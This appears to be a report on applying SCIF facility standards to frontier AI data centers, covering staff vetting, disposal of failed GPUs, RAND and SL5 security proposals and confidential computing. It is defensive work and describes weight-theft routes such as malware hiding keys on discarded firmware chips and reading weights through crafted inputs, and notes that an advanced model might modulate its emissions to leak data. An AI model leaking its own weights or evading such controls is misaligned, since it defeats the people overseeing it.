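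The government can check people in ways that a company cannot. By law, its continuing checks on cleared people draw on government records and watchlists as well as commercial and social media sources, according to PolicyRisk. Intelligence agencies may know that an applicant's business partner works for a foreign intelligence service, but would not normally tell a private employer. Lying on the government's SF-86 form is a federal crime, whereas lying on a company's version usually leads only to dismissal. Federal law also bars most private employers from using polygraph tests, though the tests' value is disputed.

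US law generally prohibits employers from rejecting citizens, refugees and most permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A company with an accredited SCIF can refuse a permanent resident unescorted access because the government requires it to. An AI company that copies the SCIF standard voluntarily could break the law by adopting a citizens-only rule, which would also exclude many of its own researchers.

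Vetting files also need protection. About a decade ago, hackers with suspected links to the Chinese state stole records on over 22 million people, mostly those who had applied for security clearances, according to ProPublica. A company's private SF-86 forms would hold the same kind of material, including debts, relatives abroad and past mistakes, about the people who can reach the weights, which would help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to approach.

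Government records would help a company decide whom to trust, but even someone with a clearance, as Edward Snowden had, may not be safe to leave alone with the racks. The most useful response for a company without access to those records is to rely less on vetting. It can require two people for sensitive work, record what they do, and give few employees access to both the encrypted weights and the keys. If it also wants cleared staff, the most direct route is a classified contract, though the government would clear only the people who needed access for that contract.

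## Failed and retired hardware under classified disposal rules

When a chip or drive fails in an ordinary data center, the owner often returns it to the manufacturer for a replacement. In a SCIF, a part that may still hold classified data can't leave until someone has removed the data or destroyed the part. The cost of this rule depends on how many faults lead to a discarded part and which parts keep data after the power goes off.

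### Clearing, purging and destroying

Volatile memory loses its contents when it loses power, and non-volatile memory keeps them. A GPU's main memory is volatile, while a solid-state drive is non-volatile. Removing data so that nobody can recover it is called sanitization. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, a NIST guide better known as SP 800-88, distinguish three methods:

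- **Clear:** overwrite or reset the storage with ordinary commands. This defeats simple recovery software but can miss areas that the commands don't reach.
- **Purge:** make recovery infeasible even in a good laboratory. The device may still work afterwards. One way is cryptographic erase, in which the owner encrypts the data from the start and later destroys the key.
- **Destroy:** make recovery infeasible and the device unusable.

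The National Security Agency's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (February 2026) gives two methods for sanitizing solid-state drives: grinding them in an approved machine or burning them at more than 500°C. It accepts removing the power only for common volatile types of memory (DRAM, SRAM and some programmable chips), which it treats as sanitized after an hour without power. The manual does not list cryptographic erase for solid-state drives, although it refers readers to NSA's lists of evaluated products for additional methods. Even after sanitization, an official must declassify the remains before anyone can recycle them.

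### Which rules are binding

NIST's guide is advisory for private companies and does not apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for them approve it. NSA's manual binds NSA's own staff and contractors. Under the manual, government contractors must follow the agency that oversees their security, so a company with a SCIF sponsored by another agency would need to ask which rules apply. The answer may be similar in practice, because STIG Viewer's *Classified Material Destruction* (2025), a Defense Department inspection item on discarded drives, cites NSA's manual and NIST's guide alongside the department's own manual and the federal regulation for contractors.

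The Tech Spec contains little about servers. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires the owner of unserviceable "office equipment", such as copiers and classified fax machines, to erase the volatile memory and remove the non-volatile memory and disks for "terminal destruction". A GPU server is not office equipment, but an accrediting official without more applicable guidance might well apply the same principle to it.

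The clause on closing a SCIF is more flexible. The owner must search the space for classified material, then dispose of or relocate computers and drives in a way the accrediting official approves. A company could move old racks to another accredited site without destroying anything. It could perhaps sell them to an agency or contractor with its own SCIF, but that market is probably much too small for 6,400 racks.

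### What each part keeps after power-off

NSA advises owners who can't identify a device's memory to ask the manufacturer for a statement of volatility, which lists the memory chips and whether they keep data. The table applies the NSA and Tech Spec rules to the main parts of a GPU server:

| Part | What remains after power-off | Could it hold weights or keys? | Likely disposal |
|---|---|---|---|
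| GPU and server memory | Nothing, after an hour | Both, but only while powered | Remove the power |
| Firmware chips | Start-up code, settings | Keys; too small for a large model's weights | Remove and destroy, unless the official accepts that they hold no user data |
| Management controller | Its own software and logs | Keys and a small part of the weights | Remove and destroy its storage |
| Network cards | Firmware, sometimes a whole operating system | Keys, perhaps part of the weights | Remove and destroy their storage |
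| Solid-state drives | Everything | Both | Grind or burn |
| Switches | Operating system and settings | Passwords and keys; weights normally only pass through | Remove and destroy their storage |

GPU memory, the largest store of weights in the racks, is among the easiest to sanitize because it is volatile and loses its contents without power. A GB200 rack can have up to 13.5 terabytes of it, according to GIGABYTE, enough for 13 copies of a one-terabyte model. The technician has to cut the power and disconnect any backup batteries, and NSA recommends holding down the power button after unplugging the machine to drain the remaining charge.

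The small chips around the GPUs are harder to deal with at disposal. The management controller is a separate small computer that lets staff restart and monitor a server remotely. Dell lists 8 gigabytes of non-volatile storage for the controller in one of its GPU servers, plus 4 megabytes of firmware memory and 32 megabytes for the server's start-up code. For a different server, Dell says users can delete the logs and their own data from the controller's firmware chip but cannot clear it completely. Supermicro's *Statement of Volatility (SOV)* also lists logic chips and fuses as non-volatile, but marks them as holding no user data.

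That distinction is helpful if the owner trusts the software. Malicious software could write stolen data to these chips for a thief to recover after the board is thrown away. A 4-megabyte chip has room for more than 100,000 encryption keys. Eight gigabytes is less than 1 percent of a one-terabyte model, but if 17 boards left the campus each day with 8 gigabytes each, they could carry out the whole model in about a week. The thief would need control of the machines and a way to collect the boards afterwards, perhaps by bribing a recycler. This would be difficult, but the risk is a good reason to destroy the larger chips even when the manufacturer says they hold no user data.

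The rule makes less sense for simpler parts. NVIDIA publishes firmware versions for the power supplies in its GB200 racks, as well as for the network cards, switches and controllers. Anything with updatable firmware has some non-volatile memory. An official who reads "non-volatile memory" literally would require the owner to take apart every failed power supply.

### How often GPUs fail

Meta's training of Llama 3 is the usual baseline for GPU failure rates. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs. Of these, 419 were unexpected, including 148 that Meta attributed to faulty GPUs and 72 to GPU memory. At the same rate per GPU, the example campus would have about 77 GPU faults a day, or 114 if memory faults are included.

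Newer data give a wide range. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs that averaged 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the South Korean company Lablup, covers a much smaller cluster of newer B200 GPUs in 2025. The table scales total interruptions, from hardware and software, to 460,000 GPUs:

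| System | Observation | Interruptions a day on the example campus |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 419 in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs | 218 |
| Meta, later job | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 132, with eight GPUs per server |
| Lablup | 17 in 55 days on 504 GPUs | 282 |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs | One every 18 minutes | 368 |

Meta's last two figures are hard to reconcile. If the failure rate per server had stayed the same, 100,000 GPUs would have had an interruption about every 50 minutes, not every 18. Larger jobs may fail in more ways, or the newer equipment may have been less reliable. Neither Meta's data nor Lablup's covers racks with 72 GPUs like those on the example campus.

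The sources also disagree about which part of a GPU is weakest. In Meta's later job, memory caused 155 interruptions and faulty GPU computation caused 50. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), which used two and a half years of errors from the Delta supercomputer, found memory more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU. Newer chips may explain part of the difference. *Leto* (2026) cites a production study in which H100 GPUs had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors as older A100s, but also more than twice as much memory. The disagreement matters little for disposal, because the memory and processor are in the same package and an owner normally has to replace both.

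### Why most faults do not end in a discarded part

Restarting the software or the machine clears many faults. Ten of the GPU failures in Lablup's cluster were identified by error code, and the recommended response to each code was to restart the job, reset the GPU or reboot the server. At ByteDance, restarting training on the same hardware fixed 22.7 percent of failures across 19 large jobs, according to *Leto*. In a separate study with 256 GPUs, a restart fixed 73 percent of failures. The remaining failures needed a reset, a repair or a replacement, so not all of them lead to a discarded part.

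Power faults, not GPU problems, caused most of the unexplained server crashes reported in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and the data center provider fixed the faults promptly.

The same machine can also fail repeatedly. One of Lablup's servers failed three times in six weeks, and three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job. Replacing a few bad parts could therefore prevent many faults.

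GPUs eventually wear out. When a row of a GPU's memory fails, the GPU can switch to a spare row. NVIDIA's rules require the owner to replace the GPU once eight rows in one section of memory have failed beyond correction. The one GPU that Lablup reports replacing never reached this limit. It had 254 correctable row replacements in 55 days, with no recorded error code, before the server stopped detecting it.

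At a rate of one replacement among 504 GPUs in 55 days, the example campus would replace about 17 GPUs a day, or 1.3 percent of its GPUs a year. A single event is very weak evidence, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from less than one a day to about 90. Interruption rates also call for caution, because a site can have fewer interruptions by removing more hardware. At Meta, faulty GPU computation became a less common cause of interruptions partly because the company aggressively isolated malfunctioning GPUs.

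### Warranties, leases and resale

A manufacturer that replaces a part under warranty normally expects the failed one back so it can repair and resell it or study why it failed. NVIDIA's *Media Retention Services* (2023) describes two paid services that let customers keep failed parts from its A100 and H100 systems, one for solid-state drives and one for other components that might retain data. The drive service requires an active support contract.

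Without such an exception, the owner has to buy every replacement. The campus's $22 billion of computing hardware works out to about $48,000 per GPU, including a share of the processors, switches and cables. The table shows the cost over a five-year hardware generation, if the warranty would otherwise have covered all five years:

| GPUs discarded per day | GPUs lost in five years | Cost if the owner discards only the failed GPU | Cost if the owner discards a tray of four |
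|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,100 | $0.4 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 17 | 31,000 | $1.5 billion | $5.9 billion |
| 50 | 91,000 | $4.4 billion | $17.5 billion |

These figures are somewhat too high, because a replacement GPU doesn't come with new switches and cables. But the middle estimate for single GPUs is already within the $1.05 billion to $3 billion range for building the whole campus as a SCIF. Discarding whole trays would be far too expensive, so the owner needs staff who can take a tray apart inside the perimeter.

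Drives cost much less. In Meta's later job, solid-state drives caused 30 of the 678 interruptions, plus some of another 122 that Meta attributed to devices on the servers' internal connections. At that rate, the example campus would have roughly 6 to 30 drive failures a day. If each drive cost $2,000, destroying every failed drive would cost about $20 million to $110 million over five years.

Destroying the racks at retirement adds a larger loss, their resale value. If five-year-old racks would sell for 10 percent of their original price, that loss would be $2.2 billion, bringing the middle-case total to about $3.8 billion, or 17 percent of what the hardware cost. Leasing may be impossible on these terms because a leasing company expects its equipment back. A lender who accepts GPUs as collateral has a similar problem because it could not seize and sell them.

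Almost all of this cost depends on how the accrediting official treats the small firmware chips. If the official agrees that a GPU board is clean after an hour without power, or after a technician has removed one or two chips, the owner can return failed boards and sell old ones. The owner would then have to destroy only the drives and other larger storage, which would probably cost less than 1 percent of the hardware's price. If the official insists on destroying every board with non-volatile memory, the owner bears the full $3.8 billion. A company should settle this with the official before ordering the racks, using the manufacturer's statements of volatility.

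### Finding the cause of a failure

Keeping failed parts also makes it harder for the manufacturer to help. The Lablup cluster had a fault that nobody noticed with two to four servers, but with 60 servers it made training take more than eight hours to start. Staff from five companies, including NVIDIA and the storage supplier, had to compare data from every layer of the system to find the cause. They cut the delay to less than eight minutes.

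In a SCIF, this data would need the same review as error logs from an air-gapped cloud. Lablup collected 126 gigabytes of monitoring data from 504 GPUs in 55 days. At that rate, the example campus would produce about two terabytes a day, so sending all of it to suppliers would open a channel large enough to carry a model's weights. It is better to bring a few of the suppliers' engineers into the SCIF, as cleared staff or under escort, and send out only short summaries.

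The owner can do some of the diagnosis alone. Meta traced 37 interruptions caused by corrupted or invalid numbers to seven servers. In one case, 32 consecutive values out of a model's two trillion suddenly became enormous. To find servers that occasionally miscalculate, Meta built a tool that runs identical training steps on different machines and compares the results. None of this requires a chip to leave the building, though a manufacturer might still need the chip to find a defect in its design.

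### Encryption, diskless servers and destruction on site

Encryption is the best way to protect data on failed drives in a company that does not need accreditation. The company encrypts everything on a drive, keeps the key elsewhere, and deletes the key when the drive fails. This works even if the drive no longer responds. It would have been useful at Meta, where a firmware bug made some drives read-only, so their data could still be read but not overwritten. Many drives encrypt data with a key stored inside the drive, which is less reliable because a broken drive may not carry out the command to erase the key.

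NSA's manual still calls for grinding or burning classified drives. Cigent's *Verified Storage Device Sanitization as a Reliable Alternative to Device Destruction* explains that the rule grew out of studies in which standard erase commands gave inconsistent results. Cigent argues that owners should be able to erase a drive and verify the result. The company sells secure storage, so it has an interest in changing the rule, but verification would address the problem those studies found. NIST's 2025 revision also addresses whether buyers can trust a vendor's erasure method. Until NSA changes its position, an accredited site should both encrypt its drives and destroy them, because encryption protects the data if someone steals a drive on its way to be destroyed.

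Diskless servers, which load their software over the network and keep weights only in volatile memory, reduce the number of drives to destroy. Lablup's cluster already stored its checkpoints centrally, each taking about 1.2 terabytes across 60 servers. Central storage puts the drives in a few racks, where a small cleared team can look after them, but it also concentrates the risk. The Lablup store grew by about 510 terabytes in 55 days, mostly from old checkpoints. Deleting them promptly leaves fewer copies to steal.

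Servers without drives can recover from a fault without a long delay. Salpekar and colleagues designed a system in which a restarted group of GPUs copies the current model from GPUs that are still running. The servers would still have management controllers and firmware chips, so removing the drives does not resolve the dispute over boards.

A contract to keep failed drives is cheap and almost always worth having. A similar contract for GPUs would cost more because the manufacturer gives up a part it could have repaired, and the price would probably approach the value of the failed part. Local repair is more promising. NVIDIA (2025) includes power supplies among the parts of its GB200 system that customers can replace themselves. If the manufacturer also trained the owner's cleared staff to repair boards, many failed boards could return to service without leaving the SCIF.

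The owner can grind irreparable boards on site. The volume is manageable, since even 50 boards a day is only about two an hour. NSA wants operators to destroy material in bulk where feasible and mix the debris, so the owner could store failed parts inside the perimeter and grind them once a week.

### Inspecting the replacements

Every discarded part needs a replacement, which an attacker could tamper with before it arrives. Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft lists threats to management controllers and start-up firmware but leaves the supply chain to separate work. The Tech Spec requires procedures for storage media that enter or leave a SCIF but does not describe how to inspect a replacement GPU.

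Cloud companies already test new hardware for faults. Google Cloud's *Proactive prevention* describes running demanding workloads on GPUs for anywhere from hours to several days to expose problems such as overheating and memory errors. If every replacement GPU spent three days in a test room and 17 arrived each day, the room would need space for about 51. These tests find faulty parts but would probably miss one that had been carefully modified.

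An inspector could also check the serial numbers against the order and compare the firmware versions with those NVIDIA publishes. Dell's *PowerEdge* support article on the H100 notes that the GPU board's firmware appears in the server's inventory only when the server is on. The inspector therefore needs a working test server, ideally one with no connection to the rest of the campus. Version numbers are weak evidence because malicious firmware can report any number. It is better to check the manufacturer's digital signature and reinstall the firmware from a trusted copy, though this may still leave malicious code behind because some controller chips cannot be cleared completely.

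Buying spares with the original order would make tampering harder. An attacker who learns that a secure campus has ordered 17 replacement GPUs can try to intercept that shipment. If the owner instead picks spares at random from a large stock inside the perimeter, the attacker would have to tamper with many parts in advance to be confident that one would reach a particular rack. At 17 failures a day, a five-year supply would be about 31,000 GPUs, or 7 percent of the campus's GPUs. The Delta study projected that large systems would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity anyway to cope with GPU failures, so some of these spares could do useful work until they are needed as replacements.

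## Technical designs that adopt part of the standard

Several groups have proposed facilities that use part of the SCIF standard and add rules written for AI. Their proposals rest on expert judgment, and no group has reported building such a facility or testing one against a skilled attacker.

### Reading rooms and RAND's benchmarks

*Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, an early proposal by Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, suggests giving auditors full access to a model inside a SCIF, with phones and storage devices left at the door. They wrote it after a Mistral model leaked in January 2024, reportedly through an employee of a company that Mistral had shared it with. A developer could prevent such leaks by only letting outsiders query the model over the internet, but auditors can do better work if they can examine the weights.

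They argued that SCIFs provide a lot of security for little money, but left the cost analysis for later. They also didn't know whether auditors would lose 20 percent of their productivity or 90 percent. At Area Development's construction rates, a 1,000-square-foot reading room would cost $350,000 to $1 million, which a frontier developer could easily afford. But the room protects only the copy inside it, and developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, according to *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights published by the research group FAR.AI.

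RAND's 2024 study looked at the places where companies store and run their models. Its 32 interviewees were 14 senior staff from AI companies, six national security officials, six security experts from industry, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. They did not all support every recommendation. The main facility measures for the top two levels are:

| | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
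| Room | Separate from untrusted equipment, hidden from windows, away from thin shared walls | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret SCI |
| Guards | People and electronic systems on every route in | Several armed guards at all times |
| Staff | Every entry logged | Nobody works alone |
| Equipment | Wi-Fi, cameras and speakers removed where feasible | Frequent inspections, such as weekly, for drill holes, bugs and swapped cables |
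| Data leaving | Hardware cap, such as 5 percent of the weights' size per year | No more than 50 gigabytes a month from an isolated network, or weights sealed in tamperproof modules |

The SL4 cap would rule out a public chatbot. For a one-terabyte model, 5 percent a year is about 1,600 bytes a second, or roughly 400 tokens of text a second for all users combined. That may be enough for a small research team. Some of RAND's experts thought such caps extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both views are reasonable if the experts had different uses in mind.

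For a one-terabyte model, SL5 allows 50 gigabytes of data to leave the isolated network each month, 12 times the SL4 cap. RAND advises companies to assume that a tenth of the model's data would be enough for a thief, and that much could leave in two months at the SL5 limit. RAND's requirement that several people review everything leaving the network therefore matters more than the allowance.

### Zones and enclaves in the SL5 draft

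The SL5 Task Force's draft standard, version 0.1 of March 2026, is the most detailed attempt to adapt SCIF rules to AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* reports about 50 participants in the group. Thiergart and colleagues count 100 people in its technical track alone, so the group may have grown. They thank security leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic and a former NSA cybersecurity director, although these people do not necessarily endorse the whole draft.

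The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. The main user would be a company whose models are close to doing AI research on their own, which makes them worth more for internal research than for sale to customers.

Thiergart and colleagues divide the company's space and computers into four parts:

- Black zones have no network path to protected information.
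- Red zones are rooms or buildings constructed to SCIF standards. All equipment on the protected network must be in a red zone, including the terminals in researchers' offices.
- The SL5 network joins the red zones, which may be in different cities. It has no connection to the internet or any other outside network.
- Weight enclaves are isolated sections of the SL5 network for machines that work directly with the weights. Each enclave must fit in one facility.

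Researchers can experiment fairly freely on the SL5 network but not inside an enclave. Inside an enclave, a program must pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it runs, and nobody may write and run code interactively. AI models may also design experiments, which run on confined machines outside the enclave. The signing rule would probably be hardest on researchers who study model internals, because they need direct access to the weights and often try many small changes in an afternoon.

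Special hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. The draft gives no figure because the right limit depends on the size of the model. To stay under the limit, a company could remove the model's reasoning from its answers, or send out only a high-level plan for a weaker model to follow. The limit protects the model's weights only if they are much larger than the outputs the company needs.

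The Foundation for American Innovation found that traffic among the GPUs in a training cluster is too heavy for many ordinary inspection tools. Capping the amount of data that leaves the enclave avoids the need to inspect all of that traffic, but an attacker inside the enclave could still spread through the cluster. The foundation therefore recommends giving the strictest protection to the management network, which controls firmware and restarts servers.

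Enclave traffic that leaves a red zone must travel in a protected distribution system. For longer links between sites, the draft requires two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the data. Thiergart and colleagues do not say whether even two devices would stop a state attacker.

The SL5 network cannot serve the public because it allows no outside connections. To sell access to the same model, the company would need a second, less protected copy elsewhere, so the draft is useful only for models kept for internal use.

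### Doors, racks and personnel tiers

The Tech Spec's entrance vestibules only block the view inside. The SL5 draft requires a mantrap vestibule at every entry and exit, with interlocking doors and sensors that keep an intruder from following an employee in. The example campus, with one perimeter per building, would need 126 mantraps, 112 of them at emergency exits. Interlocking doors could trap people in a fire, so the rule should cover only the entrances that people normally use.

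The draft puts its shielded racks in a room that has its own radio shielding. Thiergart and colleagues want this second layer partly because an advanced AI model might vary its own emissions to send out data. If one of the seven buildings on the example campus were a weight enclave, it would have about 914 of these racks, with some 4,600 openings for pipes, power and fiber. The side-channel experiments support shielding far fewer racks first, just the few that hold key servers. The draft does not settle whether the racks need to meet the full NSA 94-106 specification.

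The draft divides employees into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate staff (SenL-1) to the custodians of the weights (SenL-5):

| Level | Main obligations |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Sign a standard non-disclosure agreement and acknowledge monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Report travel and accept two-person approval for sensitive actions |
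| SenL-5 | Follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving the company |

The company repeats its background checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

Only SenL-5 staff may enter a red zone without an escort, and even they must follow the two-person rule. This is reasonable for a data hall but unworkable for an office, because the terminals are in red zones too. A company with 500 researchers below SenL-5 would need 100 custodians to escort them, even at one per five researchers. The company could promote most of its researchers to SenL-5, but then SenL-5 would no longer be a small group. Some of RAND's experts thought no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights. The draft needs a separate rule for offices where people can use the network but cannot reach the machines that hold the weights.

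### Where the draft departs from the Tech Spec

The design deliberately replaces government accreditation and clearances with the company's own. Thiergart and colleagues name two other such changes. The design protects models and company secrets instead of classified intelligence, and its conduit rule covers encrypted as well as unencrypted traffic.

They do not explain several other differences, which may be accidents of condensing a long specification:

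- Windows: the draft bans them unless a safety code requires them. The Tech Spec only tells designers to minimize them. A data hall loses nothing from a ban, but researchers may resent it in their offices.
- Sound: every red zone must have acoustic protection, at the level of either an ordinary SCIF or a room with amplified sound. The draft leaves out the Tech Spec's exemption for some areas without discussions, which would have suited data halls.
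- Alarms: guards must arrive within five minutes for any open storage area. The Tech Spec allows 15 minutes if the site has security in depth, which the draft also requires. The shorter time is probably an improvement for a data hall.
- Emissions: every red zone needs radio shielding, whereas under the Tech Spec a specialist decides site by site. The draft bases the measures on TEMPEST/1-92, a standard for testing equipment in a laboratory, which would not tell a builder how to construct a wall.
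- Cameras: the draft bans them from red zones along with microphones and video conferencing. Read literally, this would stop a company from filming technicians at the racks, which the Tech Spec lets an accrediting official approve.

The draft lets a company choose a subset of ICD 705 based on the threats it is worried about, but does not list the clauses in each subset, and its construction rules apply to every red zone. A company worried only about weights and keys could reasonably focus on doors, portable devices, cables and the racks that hold keys, and skip the rules that mainly protect office conversations. A separate RAND report could help with this choice. It describes 44 ways to steal algorithmic insights and sets out five levels of protection against them.

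The task force seems to be working on some of these problems. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026) includes a talk by Luis Cosio, who co-wrote the draft, on "AI705", an overlay on ICD 705. The talk's title mentions secure work areas and emanation protection for data centers. Separate rules for offices and data halls would resolve much of the conflict between them.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote most of the SL5 draft as additions to NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, so a company that already follows SP 800-53 can see what SL5 would add. The building rules have no equivalent in the catalogue and need a separate chapter. The Foundation for American Innovation also recommends writing the standard as additions to SP 800-53, while Guo and Tomlinson start from supercomputer design.

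### What is lost without an independent accreditor

The draft allows a company to make its site security manager the accrediting authority. That person could then both inspect and approve a wall, with no one outside the project to object when a deadline is close.

The company would also lose access to the government's TEMPEST specialist and classified threat information. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification provides meaningful security assurance.

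An outside auditor with the power to refuse approval would restore part of the check. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in AI, security and government to rank possible improvements. Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems came seventh in importance. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits and whose staff helped design the interviews. The paper discloses this conflict, and independent reviewers checked the recommendations for bias. An auditor could inspect walls, doors and alarms but would need the government's help to judge the threat at a particular site.

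### RAND's secure inference data center

The SL5 draft is meant to accommodate researchers who change their code every day. RAND's design for a secure inference data center, published in August 2026, does not need to because it is only for running models that are already trained. The design combines three techniques.

The first design is partitioning, which splits the facility into separate systems with only a few fixed connections between them, so that an attacker who breaks into one does not automatically reach the others. Data diodes, which let data through in only one direction, control those connections. A model needs at least one diode in each direction to receive questions and send answers. Diodes make it hard for an attacker to communicate back and forth with the machines inside, but the outgoing diode could still carry stolen weights, so it would need a limit on its data rate or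 a strict check on what passes through.

The third technique is formal verification, in which engineers write down mathematically what a component is allowed to do, then prove that its design can never do anything else. RAND applies it to the protocols that carry data between partitions, among other critical parts. Such proofs are practical only for fairly simple components, which is one reason the design leaves out every feature it can. The proofs also cover only what the engineers wrote down, so a verified circuit could still leak radio signals, and a dishonest manufacturer could build a different circuit.

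RAND accepts that the facility would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. The restrictions would greatly hinder a company that replaces its main model every few months, but perhaps not an agency that needs one reliable model for a year.

RAND says that organizations can build these facilities today with proven technologies, but it also calls for detailed design work and prototypes. Its claim is therefore best read as meaning that the design needs no scientific breakthrough. Two years earlier, RAND had concluded that nobody could yet reach SL5. The new design makes reaching SL5 more plausible mainly by giving up training, frequent updates and most outside connections.

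RAND is also working on a standard for SL3, a level that many more companies could reach. Jair Aguirre of RAND was scheduled to present it at the July workshop at NIST, but RAND does not appear to have published the text. In the 2024 benchmark, RAND asked SL3 facilities to have two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route to the machines, and to search frequently for intruders and regularly for unauthorized devices. It also suggested that no more than 20 people be able to copy the weights. These measures resemble the outer layers of security around a SCIF more than the SCIF itself, so an SL3 standard would probably borrow little from ICD 705.

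### Removing steps instead of guarding them

Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, describe an analysis that began with what an AI data center has to do. They used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering. Analysts using it name the losses they want to prevent, map who or what controls each step of the work, and set limits so that no step leads to a loss. Comer, who has a RAND address, and Young also removed every step that the data center could do without. They made five main choices:

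- The system tolerates delays and interruptions.
- It runs fixed software and has no networking.
- Its equipment is custom-built for the purpose.
- Few physical items may enter.
- Very few people work on site.

This approach could reduce some of the largest costs of a SCIF. For example, a hall that technicians visit twice a year needs far fewer escorts than one they visit every day. If 17 GPUs a day failed on the example campus and nobody replaced them for six months, about 3,100 GPUs, or 0.7 percent of the total, would be out of service by the end. If each failure also disabled the other three GPUs in its tray, the figure would be 2.7 percent. An owner could easily tolerate either loss. A failed pump, switch or storage drive is a bigger problem because it can stop many GPUs, so the design would need spares that take over automatically.

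Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to general-purpose equipment has "limited upside". They also report that the method helped executives agree on a strategy in two days instead of two months. Their evidence is favorable comments from executives, and they cite no comparison with another method or test of the resulting design.

The choices in the analysis closely resemble the limits that RAND later accepted for its inference data center, so the analysis may have been an early stage of that project. A system that allows interruptions in service seems a poor fit for emergency response, one of the uses RAND recommends.

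### Moving the boundary into the chip

A SCIF protects weights by keeping people away from the machines. The alternative is to assume that someone may reach the machines and make sure that they find only encrypted data. Confidential computing does this with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the rest of the computer can't read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out how it could work for running AI models. The basic process is:

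1. The company encrypts the weights before sending them to the data center.
2. The chip checks its own firmware as it starts up. It then uses a key built into the hardware to sign a record of what it is running. This is called attestation.
3. The company compares the record with a list of approved software. If they match, it sends the weights in a form that only this chip can decrypt.
4. The chip decrypts the weights in its protected memory and runs only approved code.
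5. The chip encrypts any sensitive data again before it leaves.

If this worked perfectly, a technician who stole a drive or tapped a cable would get nothing useful. Attestation would also expose a counterfeit replacement GPU. The company could then relax some rules on escorts and failed parts.

RAND's interviewees overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step. In the ranking by Gekker and colleagues, it came fourth in importance, a tamper-proof module for weights eighth, and formal verification ninth. VentureBeat cites a survey in which 75 percent of organizations were adopting confidential computing, but only 18 percent had it in production. A consortium that promotes the technology helped conduct the survey.

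The biggest gap is in protection against physical attack. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial confidential computing is not designed to stop attacks on the hardware itself. A SCIF exists largely to keep such attackers out. Encryption also doesn't hide the chip's emissions from a probe.

Current chips have other weaknesses. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs depend on the server's main processor for memory protection and code checks, so an attacker who defeats that processor's protections may also defeat the GPU's. Thiergart and colleagues want the GPU to control its own memory.

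They also warn about attacks that combine permitted operations. For example, running a model involves multiplying its weights by lists of numbers. An attacker who could choose a list of zeros with a single one in it, and see the result, could read out the weights one column at a time. One defense is for the chip's firmware to accept operations only in an approved order. Another is to combine many small steps into one larger program whose intermediate results never leave the chip.

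Large models make the engineering harder because they run on many GPUs that constantly exchange data. According to VentureBeat, the links among the GPUs in one Nvidia Rubin rack carry 260 terabytes a second, twice as much as in the previous generation. The SL5 draft requires encryption on all of these links, and the chips must encrypt the data without slowing the exchange.

In 2024 RAND proposed a more radical solution for SL5, a sealed module that can run and fine-tune a model but has no way to output its weights. It would have a tamperproof case, like the devices that banks and internet companies use to guard encryption keys. A one-terabyte model would fill the memory of about six GPUs in a GB200 rack, so the module would be at least the size of a server tray. RAND knew of no existing version. RAND also specified "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for cryptographic hardware,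 but that standard has only four levels.

Chip makers need years to add such features, so an AI company has to ask for them long before it buys the chips. The company also has to trust the manufacturer, because a backdoor added in the factory could bypass every other protection while the chip's attestation still looked correct.

Chip security can limit what a dishonest technician gets, but until accelerators can resist physical attack, it cannot replace control over who touches the hardware. RAND and Thiergart et al. both call for chip security in addition to a secure building.

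### Which requirements each design keeps

The table compares the designs with the main SCIF requirements. "Changed" means that a design uses a stricter or weaker version of the requirement. RAND describes its inference data center as an SL5 facility, so it shares a column with the 2024 SL5 benchmark. The last column shows which requirements would remain if a company relied on the chip alone.

| SCIF requirement | RAND SL4 | RAND SL5 and secure inference | SL5 draft | Chip alone |
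|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government accreditation | Dropped | Dropped | Changed: company officer decides | Dropped |
| Solid walls, floor and ceiling | Changed: separate room, no thin shared walls | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| Security in depth | Changed: guards on every route | Kept, with armed guards | Kept | Dropped |
| Controlled doors | Changed: two locked doors or checkpoints | Kept | Changed: mantraps at every door | Dropped |
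| Alarms and response times | Changed: guards and electronic systems, no set time | Kept | Changed: five minutes for all open storage | Changed: chip detects tampering |
| Government clearances | Changed: company screening | Changed: company needs an equivalent | Changed: five company levels | Dropped |
| Escorts for visitors | Changed: no outside access to the weights | Changed: nobody works alone | Changed: SenL-5 escorts, two people present | Dropped |
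| Limits on portable devices | Changed: none near the machines | Changed: none near the machines | Changed: no wireless devices, cameras or microphones | Dropped |
| Soundproofing | Dropped | Kept | Changed: no exemption for silent rooms | Dropped |
| TEMPEST review | Changed: simple precautions | Kept | Changed: shielding everywhere, plus shielded racks | Dropped |
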